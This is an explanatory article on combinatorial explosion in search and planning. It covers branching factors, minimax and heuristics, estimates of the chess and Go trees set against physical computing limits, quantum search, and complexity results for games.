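# Combinatorial explosion in search and planning, and what it implies about intelligence

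## Why choices multiply: options, steps and search trees

Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gains parts. It matters most in search and planning, where a person or program has to choose a sequence of actions and each action leads to further choices.

If the number of options at each step does not depend on earlier choices, the number of possible plans is the product of those numbers. Three ways to travel, five hotels and two restaurants make 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 different weekends. A ten-day holiday with a choice of ten activities each day has 10^10, or ten billion, possible plans. Reading through them at one per second would take about 317 years.

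If the travel company adds an eleventh day, again with ten activities, the number of possible itineraries grows tenfold, to 10^11. If it instead keeps the ten days and adds an eleventh activity to each, the number grows only by a factor of about 2.6, to 11^10, or about 25.9 billion. Both changes add ten activities to the brochure, so the difference comes entirely from where they are added.

The branching factor b is the average number of options at each step, and the depth d is the number of steps looked ahead. (In games, a step is one player's move, called a ply.) The number of possible sequences is b^d. It grows exponentially with d, because each extra step multiplies it by b, but only polynomially with b when d is fixed. For a ten-day holiday with ten options for each day's activity, doubling the options multiplies the number of plans by 2^10, or 1,024, while doubling the days multiplies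 it by ten billion. A search that can check N sequences can reach a depth of log N / log b. With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search three steps deeper in the same time.

The number of possible orderings grows differently. Ten errands leave ten choices for the first, nine for the second and so on, so they can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 ways, written 10! and equal to 3,628,800. That is far below 10^10, or ten billion, because each errand uses up an option. But an eleventh errand multiplies the count by 11 and a twelfth by 12. Because the multiplier keeps rising, n! eventually overtakes b^n for any fixed b. It passes 10^n at n = 25.

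| n | Two options at each of n steps (2^n) | Ten options at each of n steps (10^n) | Orderings of n items (n!) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 10^30 | 2.7 × 10^32 |

### Trees and states

A search tree is a diagram of all these sequences. The starting point sits at the top, one branch leaves it for each option, and each branch splits again at the next step, until there are about b^d end points at depth d. Exhaustive search goes through all of them. Most of the tree's points, called nodes, are in the bottom layer. With b = 10 and d = 5, the course notes *02 Search Algorithms* count 111,110 nodes below the start, 100,000 of them in the bottom layer. When the depth of the answer is unknown, a program can therefore search to depth 1, start over and search to depth 2, and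 so on, with little extra work. In the same example, this brings the total to 123,450 nodes.

A search can run out of memory before it runs out of time. With ten options at each step and a thousand bytes per node, a search that works through the tree layer by layer and keeps every node would need about 99 petabytes at depth 14. A search that follows one line to its end before backing up stores only that line and the untried options beside it. With b options per step and a depth of d, that is roughly b × d entries, although the search still has to go through the b^d nodes.

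A state is a situation that can arise, such as a position on a board, and the tree usually contains the same state many times. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 legal positions, because players can reach the same position by placing their marks in different orders. Edelkamp and Korf (1998), in *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces*, point out that the tree can be exponentially larger than the network of distinct states. It can be infinite even when the number of states is finite, since a player who may undo a move can go back and forth forever. Merging all the duplicates generally requires storing every state already visited, and large problems have more states than any memory can hold.

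Some duplicates are easy to avoid, though. A Rubik's Cube has six faces and three ways to turn each, which gives 18 possible moves. Turning the same face twice in a row is pointless, since one turn would do, and ruling that out leaves 15. Turns of opposite faces can also be swapped without changing the result, so a program needs to try only one of the two orders. This leaves 15 options after some moves and 12 after others, and Edelkamp and Korf calculate a long-run branching factor of about 13.35. At a depth of 18 moves, the tree that includes these duplicates is more than 150 times larger than the tree that leaves them out.

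Their definition of branching factor, the number of nodes at one depth divided by the number at the depth above, handles such uneven trees. Averaging the number of moves over all positions gives the wrong figure. For a sliding puzzle with five tiles, that average is 2.33, but the true branching factor is 2.41, because central positions, which offer more moves, appear more often in the tree than in a plain count of positions. Over fifty moves, this error compounds to a factor of about 5.5.

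### Choosing a move by looking ahead

In a two-player game the opponent chooses half the moves, so a program cannot just search for the sequence that suits it best. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a method for handling this that programmers still teach. The program generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position, giving higher numbers to positions that are better for the program, and works backwards using a rule called minimax. A position where the program is to move gets the highest value among its successors, and one where the opponent is to move gets the lowest, since the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program.

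*Adversarial Search* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) includes a two-ply tree small enough to work through by hand. Max, the player to move, can go left or right, and Min, the opponent, then has three replies.

- After left, the replies lead to positions worth 3, 2 and 1 to Max. Min picks the 1, so left is worth 1.
- After right, they lead to positions worth 0, +10 and −10. Min picks the −10, so right is worth −10.

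Max goes left. The +10 on the right is the best outcome in the tree, but it doesn't affect the decision because Min would never allow it.

If the search reaches the end of the game, the values at the bottom of the tree are wins, draws and losses, and minimax plays perfectly. Helmert's *Board Games* (2025) states that Max is guaranteed at least the computed value however Min plays, and that the amount of search grows as b^d. In chess, this makes even a shallow search impractical. *Combinatoric Explosion* estimates that searching ten plies would take over 18 years, at 30 moves per position and one position per microsecond.

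So programs stop searching early and estimate. An evaluation function is a formula or neural network that assigns a number to a state without searching further. Shannon's example for chess counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted the opponent's total, and made small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. A rook against two pawns scores 5 − 2 = +3. He called his correction weights rough estimates, and he recognized that the formula can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula would count White as a queen ahead. The program therefore has to search further, through the exchanges, until the position is quiet. Helmert notes that the estimate should be accurate but also quick to compute, since more time spent on each position leaves less for searching deeper.

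It is worth seeing what a perfect evaluation function would do. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and (in the usual version) whoever takes the last match wins. Write the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is lost against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

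- 3 is 011, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. The columns hold two, one and two ones, so the player to move can win.
- Taking two matches from the first pile leaves 1, 4 and 5, or 001, 100 and 101. The columns now hold two, zero and two, all even, and the opponent is lost.

The game tree for large piles is enormous, but a player with this rule only needs to look one move ahead. Shannon knew of no simple, exact function of this kind for chess and doubted that anyone would find one.

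### Heuristics and the effective branching factor

Evaluation functions are one kind of heuristic, a rule or estimate that guides a search but does not by itself guarantee the best answer. In a one-player puzzle, the heuristic is often an estimate of how many steps remain. A widely used search method called A* (pronounced "A star") adds that estimate to the number of steps already taken and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If the estimate never exceeds the smallest number of steps actually remaining, A* is guaranteed to return a shortest solution.

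No heuristic helps if the problem has no pattern to exploit. Newell and Simon (1976), in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, imagine solutions scattered at random among the candidates. Nobody could then search more intelligently than anybody else, though somebody might get lucky. Where there is a pattern, using it can remove the need to try candidates at all. Their example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares to cover with 31 dominoes. The missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible and there is no need to try every arrangement. Newell and Simon caution that somebody still had to find this way of looking at the board, which may also be a search, through a different space.

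A search usually has some guidance, but not enough to lead it straight to the answer. The effective branching factor, b*, measures the factor by which a given method's work grows with each extra step of depth. It is the branching factor of a regular tree with the same depth and the same number of nodes as the method generated. Suppose a problem offers ten options at each step, the answer lies four steps down, and a program finds it after generating 121 nodes, including the start. Its effective branching factor is 3, because 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. The full tree to that depth has 11,111 nodes.

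A lecture slide titled *Effective Branching Factor* compares blind search with A* under two heuristics. For solutions 14 steps deep, blind search generated 3,473,941 nodes, an effective branching factor of 2.83. A* generated 539 nodes with the weaker heuristic (a factor of 1.44) and 113 with the better one (1.23). Growth by a factor of 1.23 per step is still exponential. If these rates held for 100 steps, A* with the better heuristic would generate around a billion nodes, and blind search roughly 10^45.

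Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, applied the same measure to the Soma Cube, a puzzle in which seven pieces must fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. They estimated from samples that a solver has about 29 possible placements per step on average, with fewer as the cube fills up. They started with random placement and backtracking, then added improvements such as filling the cells in a fixed order and abandoning any arrangement with a sealed pocket of one or two cells, which is too small for any piece. The largest reduction came from combining a list of dead ends with landmarks, which are partial assemblies that the program had found beforehand to lead to many solutions. But the more landmarks the program stored, the longer the preparation took. A low b* during solving can therefore leave out much of the work done beforehand.

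Researchers have disagreed over how a heuristic affects the growth of a search. Korf and colleagues concluded that it reduces the effective depth but not the effective branching factor. If it cut the depth by k steps, the work would fall from b^d to b^(d−k), a reduction by a factor of b^k however long the plan. *Serious Flaws in Korf et al.'s Analysis on Time Complexity of A\** (2008) objects that this result, even if correct, cannot rule out a lower branching factor. With ten options per step, cutting the depth by four steps reduces the work by a factor of 10,000 at any plan length, whereas halving the branching factor reduces it by a factor of about 1,000 at ten steps and a million at twenty.

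A theorem by Alexander Russell and his co-authors supports the objection in some cases. A heuristic lowers the effective branching factor if its error stays within fixed percentages of the true remaining cost, the largest underestimate and largest overestimate add up to less than 100 percent, and there are not too many near-optimal solutions. Whether a given real problem has a heuristic that accurate has to be tested by experiment.

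### Two questions

Combinatorial explosion bears on the dispute over whether intelligence is computation. People can plan a decent ten-day holiday in an evening without going through ten billion plans. A program with a good heuristic doesn't go through them all either, so comparing people with exhaustive search can't settle whether they are computing. Settling it would require evidence of how people avoid most of the search tree, and whether a program could avoid it in the same way or with as little effort.

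The other question is whether the explosion limits what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans, or human organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The effective branching factor, b*, matters more here than the raw one. A million times more computing adds six steps of lookahead when b* is 10, about twenty when it is 2, and about 67 when it is 1.23. Any limit would depend on how low b* can go for the problems such a system would face, and on how much the system would gain from looking further ahead or from finding the best plan when it already has a good one.

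## The size of the chess tree, set against physical limits

The best-known estimate of a search tree's size is Shannon's for chess. He put the average number of legal moves in a position at about 30, using the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's counts from a large number of master games. A move by White and a reply by Black then give about 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, so there are about (10^3)^40, or 10^120, ways to play from the opening position. Chess writers call this the Shannon number.

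Shannon thought his estimate of 10^120 variations was conservative, because it assumed games of 40 moves that end when one player resigns, whereas a machine would have to calculate on to checkmate. He wrote that a computer checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That bound is correct but far too low, since 10^120 microseconds is 10^114 seconds, or about 3 × 10^106 years.

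Small changes to the assumptions change the total greatly. Without the rounding, 30^80 is about 10^118. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Victor Allis assumed 35 moves per position and 80 plies, and arrived at about 10^123. The five extra moves per position make the tree about 230,000 times larger.

### Exact counts, sensible games and the longest game

Programmers have since counted the opening plies exactly. White has 20 first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, and the totals grow as follows.

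| Plies played | Possible games | Distinct positions | Games per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 4 | 197,281 | 72,078 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | 9,417,681 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 84,998,978,956 | 988,187,354 | 86 |
| 10 | 69,352,859,712,417 | 85,375,278,064 | 812 |

The count of possible chess games now extends to 15 plies, at which there are about 2.0 × 10^21. Shannon's average of 30 moves per position would give 1.4 × 10^22, about seven times too many, because players have fewer moves available at the start of a game. From the eleventh ply to the fifteenth, each ply multiplies the number of games by between 30 and 33, which is close to his average.

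The right-hand columns matter more for what follows. Between the tenth ply and the eleventh, the number of games grows about thirtyfold but the number of distinct positions grows only about 8.5-fold, because many different games lead to the same position.

Most of these games are absurd. The count includes every continuation after a player leaves a queen where a pawn will take it. In a 2015 video, the mathematician James Grime suggested counting only sensible games, with about three reasonable moves at each ply, and gave a figure of around 10^40 for games of 80 plies. Exactly three moves per ply gives 3^80, or about 1.5 × 10^38; reaching 10^40 takes an average of about 3.2. Either way, ignoring the bad moves shrinks the tree by a factor of around 10^80. But somebody has to judge which moves are sensible in each position, and sacrificing a queen sometimes wins. The figure is therefore a rough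 guide to what a strong player might consider, not a count of the lines a proof would have to cover.

Shannon's number also assumes that every game has a typical length, so it is not the number of possible games. Until 2014 a game could go on forever, because a draw by threefold repetition, or after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, took effect only if a player claimed it. The international chess federation, FIDE, then made the draw automatic after a fivefold repetition, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (Yim, 2026) proves that a game can now last at most 17,697 plies.

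The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Only captures and pawn moves reset the 75-move count:

- Sixteen pawns can make six moves each, for 96 pawn moves.
- The players can capture every piece except the kings, for 30 captures.
- The pawns start face to face, so for all of them to get through, at least eight of the captures must be made by pawns. Those eight appear in both totals.

That leaves 96 + 30 − 8 = 118 stretches of play, each at most 150 plies long. A stretch is one ply shorter when a different player ended the previous one, and Yim shows that this must happen at least three times. The upper limit is therefore 118 × 150 − 3 = 17,697 plies, and others had already constructed legal games of that length.

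At an average of 30 legal moves per ply, there would be about 10^26,000 games of the maximum length alone. This figure is crude, since the average in such strange games may be quite different from 30, but it is far larger than Shannon's 10^120, which estimates the search needed to cover ordinary games.

### Positions are far fewer than games

Shannon also considered a second way to play perfect chess, which was to give the machine a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position. He estimated its size by placing all 32 pieces on the 64 squares. There are 64!/32! ways to do that if every piece is different. Swapping two identical pieces changes nothing, so he divided by 8! for each side's pawns and by 2 for each pair of rooks, knights and bishops:

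64! / (32! × (8!)^2 × (2!)^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^42, or roughly 10^43.

This formula counts impossible positions, such as those with pawns on the first rank, and leaves out every position that follows a capture or promotion.

The modern figure comes from a sampling project. The computer scientist John Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*, gives the number of legal positions as approximately 4.8 × 10^44. He began with a numbered list of candidate positions that includes every legal one along with many illegal ones. According to *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021), that list has 8.73 × 10^45 entries. He then drew a million entries at random, and he and Peter Österlund worked out which were legal. For each one they had to find either a game that reaches the position or a proof that no game can. Tromp, posting as johntromp in *On the number of chess positions*, reported that 56,011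 of the million were legal, with a correction factor of about 0.98 for positions that appear on the list more than once. The estimate follows directly:

8.73 × 10^45 × 0.056011 × 0.98013 ≈ 4.79 × 10^44.

The uncertainty at 95 percent confidence is 0.04 × 10^44, or less than one percent, which is about what a random sample of this size should give. The estimate is much more reliable than any figure for the number of games because it comes from a sample with a known error. The Shannon number is based on a guess about averages.

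The number of legal positions in Go is known exactly. Each of the 361 points on a full-size board is empty, black or white, so MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives an upper bound of 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172. A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point, and about 1.2 percent of the arrangements are legal. Tromp finished the computation on 20 January 2016, and the forum post *Number of legal 19X19 positions computed* (2016) lists all 171 digits of the answer, which is about 2.08 × 10^170.

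Chess has about 10^75 times as many games of typical length as positions. A physical limit that rules out searching through all those games may therefore still allow a search through all the positions.

### Where the physical limits come from

The laws of physics limit how fast a computer can run and how much it can store, and they set a minimum on the heat it gives off. People often quote these limits together, although they have different sources and apply to different things.

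According to Rolf Landauer's limit, a computer that erases a bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Under the basic laws of motion, different starting states always lead to different later states. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference between the two cases must therefore end up somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

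By the same argument, flipping a bit has no minimum heat output, because turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information. John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off this much energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps. Landauer's limit therefore applies only to discarding information, and in principle a carefully designed machine can avoid nearly all of this heat. In practice, machines make errors, and correcting them requires discarding the faulty bits.

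An ordinary computer would still need energy to erase bits. Erasing one bit for each of Shannon's 10^120 games at room temperature would take 2.9 × 10^99 joules. That is about 10^30 times the total energy of the observable universe, which *The Observer World* (2026), a paper on cryptography, puts at about 10^69 joules.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann's limit restricts how fast a computer can process information. In its usual form, it is the computer's energy, mc^2, divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. In a 1965 paper, Bremermann concluded from physical limits of this kind that no computer could ever examine the whole tree of move sequences in chess. He thought a computer might still play perfectly or nearly so by combining approximate analysis with limited search, although the theory of how to do that was lacking.

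Lloyd notes that physicists later criticized Bremermann's derivation, arguing among other things that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd bases his own limit on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/(2E) of time to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second.

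Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc^2, or 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and its maximum speed is 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. That is four times Bremermann's figure, since 2/πħ equals 4/h. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each of N processors gets one Nth of the energy and runs N times more slowly.

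A computer's memory capacity depends on its entropy, which measures how many distinct states its matter can be in. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop could store about 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

No known technology could build such a machine. To use all its energy for computing, the laptop would have to turn its whole mass into radiation at about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than about one error in every ten billion operations, and correcting errors even at that rate would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also gives a less extreme estimate for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains on the order of 10^25 atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 10^40 operations per second.

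Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extends the calculation to everything we could have observed since the Big Bang. He multiplies the density of matter ρ by c^2 to get energy per unit of volume, then by c^3 t^3 for the volume that light could have crossed in the age of the universe t. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t once more gives the total:

number of operations ≈ ρ c^5 t^4 / ħ.

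Taking the universe's density as about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and its age as about 10^10 years, Lloyd estimates that it could have performed roughly 10^120 operations. It could have used about 10^90 bits, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can also store information, which nobody can calculate properly without a quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd deliberately ignores small numerical factors, so the exponent could easily be off by one. *The Observer World* gives 10^121 operations, while putting its energy and age for the universe into the Margolus–Levitin formula gives about 2.6 × 10^120. These differences don't matter here.

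For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the world's computers performed 10^31 operations over two years around the start of the century, and he deliberately estimated high.

### How many plies a budget buys

The formula d = log N / log b converts these limits into search depths, where N is the number of positions examined and b is the number of moves considered in each. The depths rest on the generous assumption that examining a position takes one operation. The table uses b = 35, as Allis did, and b = 3, for a hypothetical player who knows the three sensible moves in every position.

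| Computer | Positions examined | Depth if b = 35 | Depth if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 positions per second, for one year | 3.2 × 10^25 | 16.5 plies | 53 plies |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, for one year | 3.2 × 10^47 | 30.8 plies | 100 plies |
| The ultimate laptop, for one year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 37.7 plies | 122 plies |
| The universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 77.7 plies | 252 plies |

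The first row is about what one of today's largest supercomputers could search in a year if each position took one operation. To get its depth, multiply 10^18 operations per second by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, take the logarithm, which is 25.5, and divide by log 35, which is 1.544. Using the whole universe instead multiplies the number of operations by more than 10^94 and adds 61 plies. Doubling a computer's speed adds about a fifth of a ply.

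Assuming 1,000 operations per position would reduce every depth in the b = 35 column by only about two plies. Changing b has a much larger effect. A supercomputer choosing among three moves at each position would search deeper in a year than the ultimate laptop choosing among 35, although this ignores the computation needed to select those three moves.

The depth in the bottom row is surprisingly close to the length of a typical game, 80 plies. With b = 35, the universe could search to just over two plies short of that, and with Shannon's b = 30 it could reach 81 and just finish. It is a coincidence that Shannon and Lloyd both arrived at 10^120, Shannon from the habits of chess masters and Lloyd from the density of matter. Because the figures match, the popular claim that the universe could not search all games of ordinary length depends on how one rounds the branching factor. The full tree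 is safely out of reach because legal games can go on for thousands of plies, and because the 10^120 operations would require every particle in the observable universe to have been used to compute chess since the beginning of time.

### The comparison with atoms

Popular accounts usually argue that no computer will ever solve chess because there are at least 10^120 chess games and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

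The numbers in the comparison between chess games and atoms are sound. Lloyd's figures imply about 10^80 protons and neutrons, and since most atoms are hydrogen, the number of atoms is similar. But the number of atoms limits storage, so the comparison shows that nobody could write down every game, even using one atom per game. A search doesn't have to write them down, because it can follow one line at a time. For an 80-ply game with 35 moves per position, that takes only a few thousand entries of memory. The relevant limit for this kind of search is the number of operations, 10^120, rather than the number of atoms, 10^80.

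A more serious problem with the argument is that solving chess doesn't require going through the games. A program could make a table with one entry for each position and fill it in backwards, first marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It would then mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It would repeat this step until nothing changed, and the remaining positions would be draws. The finished table is Shannon's dictionary, filled in by calculation, and its size depends on the number of positions, 4.8 × 10^44.

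Consider the memory first. Two bits are enough to record a win, a draw or a loss, so the table needs about 10^45 bits. Storing one bit per nucleus in ordinary matter, at 10^25 nuclei per kilogram, takes about 10^20 kilograms. That is roughly a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, or one part in 60,000 of the mass of the Earth. The 75-move rule makes things worse, because the result can depend on how many plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Allowing for all 150 values of that count raises the total to about 1.4 × 10^22 kilograms, or a fifth of the Moon. (This ignores the rule on repeated positions, as Shannon did.)

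An older version of the estimate is much too pessimistic. Albert Zobrist, in an encyclopedia article quoted in Rapaport's course notes *Chess* (2002), put the number of positions at about 10^42 and wrote that storing each on something the size of an atom would take a memory about the size of the Earth. At 10^25 atoms per kilogram, 10^42 atoms have a mass of 10^17 kilograms, and the Earth is about 60 million times heavier.

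The amount of calculation is less of an obstacle. With 35 moves in each position, the program has to look at about 1.7 × 10^46 moves, or 1.7 × 10^49 operations if each move takes 1,000. One kilogram of ordinary matter running at Lloyd's limit could perform that many operations in about 53 years, and the ultimate laptop could do so in a thirtieth of a second. Neither has room for the table, but a machine large enough to hold it would be much faster than it needed to be.

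The energy is also within what physics allows. If the machine erased one bit in every operation at room temperature, it would give off about 5 × 10^28 joules. The Sun produces that much in a little over two minutes.

Solving chess this way would still be impractical. At 10^18 positions per second, visiting every position once would take 1.5 × 10^19 years, about a billion times the age of the universe. Moving the data would also be a problem. Lloyd points out that reading only 10^23 bits of memory through a single channel carrying 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years. Reading 10^45 bits that way would take about 3 × 10^25 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of channels working at once. These are obstacles of engineering and scale, however, and the physical limits that prevent listing every game of chess do not rule out solving chess, even by this clumsy method.

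### Go, and why counting positions doesn't settle the matter

For Go, a table of positions is also too large to store. There are 2.08 × 10^170 positions, while Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. Even counting gravity as storage, the universe has too little capacity by a factor of 10^50. Treating rotations, reflections and swapped colours as the same position reduces the total by a factor of only about 16. The American Go E-Journal (2016) notes that even a 13 × 13 board has about as many positions as the universe has atoms.

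Under some versions of the rules of Go, a table of positions wouldn't contain enough information to determine which moves are legal. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) deals with the version in which placing a stone may not recreate any earlier board. Whether a move is legal then depends on the whole history of the game, so two players looking at identical boards may have different moves available. The American Go E-Journal reports that the number of possible games is more than a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

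A proof that solves Go doesn't have to visit every position, so the count doesn't show that Go can never be solved. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* explains that a proof that one player wins needs only one good move wherever the winner is to play, together with every legal reply by the opponent. The proof can leave out every position that arises only after some other move by the winner. Pruning methods exploit this, and they have helped to solve several smaller games. When asked in an online discussion whether his count gave a useful clue to how hard Go is to solve, Tromp answered "No clue, literally", and called the two things almost entirely unrelated.

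In the extreme case, a player can learn something about the result without searching at all. Shannon gives the example of chess altered so that a player may pass instead of moving. White then has at least a draw from the opening position. If White has a winning first move, White can play it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position with the colours reversed, so Black has no winning move either. The altered game has a tree at least as large as that of ordinary chess, yet the proof takes only a few sentences and would be no longer for a board a hundred times larger. It doesn't tell White how to play after the first move, and it fails for real chess, where passing is illegal. In Nim, the rule about even columns also gives the winning moves.

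Counting can therefore show that a particular method is hopeless, but showing that all methods are requires an argument about the problem itself.

### What quantum search changes

Lloyd's limits apply to quantum computers too, since he derived them from quantum mechanics. A quantum computer cannot perform more operations per second than these limits allow, but for some problems it needs fewer operations than a classical computer.

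Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm for search in 1996. Suppose exactly one of N candidates is a solution, and the only way to find it is to test candidates. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 tests on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N. For a million candidates, that is about 785 tests instead of 500,000.

A quantum computer can hold all the candidates at once, each with a number called an amplitude. When someone measures the computer's state, the chance of getting a particular candidate is the square of its amplitude. At the start, all the amplitudes are equal, so measuring immediately would be no better than guessing. Each round of the algorithm then does two things: it reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude, and it replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of them all. With four candidates, one round is enough:

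- All four amplitudes start at 1/2, so each candidate has a 1/4 chance.
- Testing reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and their average is 1/4.
- Each wrong candidate becomes 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. The solution becomes 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.

A measurement now gives the solution with certainty after a single test, where an ordinary computer might need three. With a larger number of candidates, N, each early round adds about 2/√N to the solution's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N.

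A quantum search of b^d sequences takes about b^(d/2) tests, so the same number of tests reaches twice as deep. The work still grows exponentially, but the effective branching factor falls from b to √b, or from 35 to about 5.9. For a puzzle with 35 options per step and one hidden solution, Lloyd's 10^120 operations would reach about 155 steps instead of 78. If k quantum computers each search a separate part of the candidates, the search finishes only √k times sooner.

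Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better on this problem. Each quantum test can be spread over all N candidates, but its total weight is fixed at 1. After T tests, the total weight is T, so some candidate has received no more than T/N. If that candidate were the solution, the computer's final state would differ from its final state with no solution by at most about 2T/√N. Unless T is comparable to √N, that difference is too small for a measurement to detect reliably.

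The proof assumes that testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others, as in the case Newell and Simon imagined, where solutions are scattered at random. In that case, a quantum computer can at best reduce the number of tests to roughly its square root. If a problem has a pattern, an algorithm that uses it may do much better, on either a quantum computer or an ordinary one.

Grover's algorithm searches for a hidden item, so it doesn't apply directly to chess, where the value of a move depends on every reply to it. Later quantum algorithms, beginning with one by Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann in 2007, evaluate trees of alternating choices in a number of steps close to the square root of the number of end points. For Shannon's 10^120 games, this would be around 10^60 steps. At one operation per step, the ultimate laptop would need about 58 years, and a kilogram of ordinary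 matter would need about three trillion years. For Go, with about 250 moves per position and 211 plies in a typical game, the tree has around 10^505 end points. The square root of that is more than 10^250, still far more steps than the universe could have performed.

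## What complexity theory proves about games and planning

Complexity theorists try to prove that any method for solving a problem, including ones nobody has invented yet, needs time or memory that grows at least at a certain rate with the size of the input, n. That size might be the width of a board or the length of a puzzle's description. Theorists usually consider the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size.

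### Four classes of problem

The basic distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n^3, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. Four classes of yes-or-no question cover most search problems.

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. One is whether a road map has a route of under 500 kilometres between two towns, since a program needs to deal with each junction only once.
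- NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Can a salesman visit 50 towns and return home within 3,000 kilometres? Checking a given route takes 50 additions, but there are about 3 × 10^62 routes.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Who wins a game that must end within n moves is usually such a question, because minimax can follow one line of play at a time.
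- EXPTIME contains the questions that a program can answer in 2^n steps, or 2 raised to some fixed power of n. Games that can go on much longer belong here, because a program can solve them with a table of all positions, whose number is exponential in the size of the board.

Each class contains the one before it. A program can solve any NP problem in polynomial memory by trying candidate solutions one at a time and reusing the same space. A program with n^k bits of memory has at most 2^(n^k) possible memory contents, so it either finishes within about that many steps or repeats itself forever.

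Proving that the classes differ is much harder. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more time lets programs solve more problems, which implies that P and EXPTIME differ. The argument uses a program D that reads the text of another program, n symbols long, runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose some polynomial-time program Q always agreed with D. Adding enough blank lines to Q's text makes n large enough for Q to finish within 2^n steps. On that text, D gives the opposite answer to Q, which is a contradiction.

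So at least one of the three steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME is a real increase. Most theorists expect all three to be, but nobody has proved it for any of them. Nobody has even ruled out that P equals PSPACE.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. The translation is called a reduction. A polynomial-time method for one complete problem would give one for every problem in the class.

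### Chess on an n × n board

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. In their version of chess, each side has one king, the number of other pieces grows with the board, and no rule ends a game for lack of progress.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game on logical formulas that Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had already shown to be EXPTIME-complete. The players take turns changing one of their own yes-or-no variables, and a player loses by making a particular formula true. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein designed chess positions that in effect force the players to play this formula game. A program that could evaluate every chess position quickly could therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME quickly.

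Since P and EXPTIME are different, no such program exists. For some fixed c above zero, any program that always gives the right answer needs at least 2^(n^c) steps on some positions, on arbitrarily large boards. This holds whatever heuristics the program uses, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. However, it applies only to deterministic programs. Nobody has proved that a program that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong couldn't solve the problem in polynomial time, though few theorists think one could.

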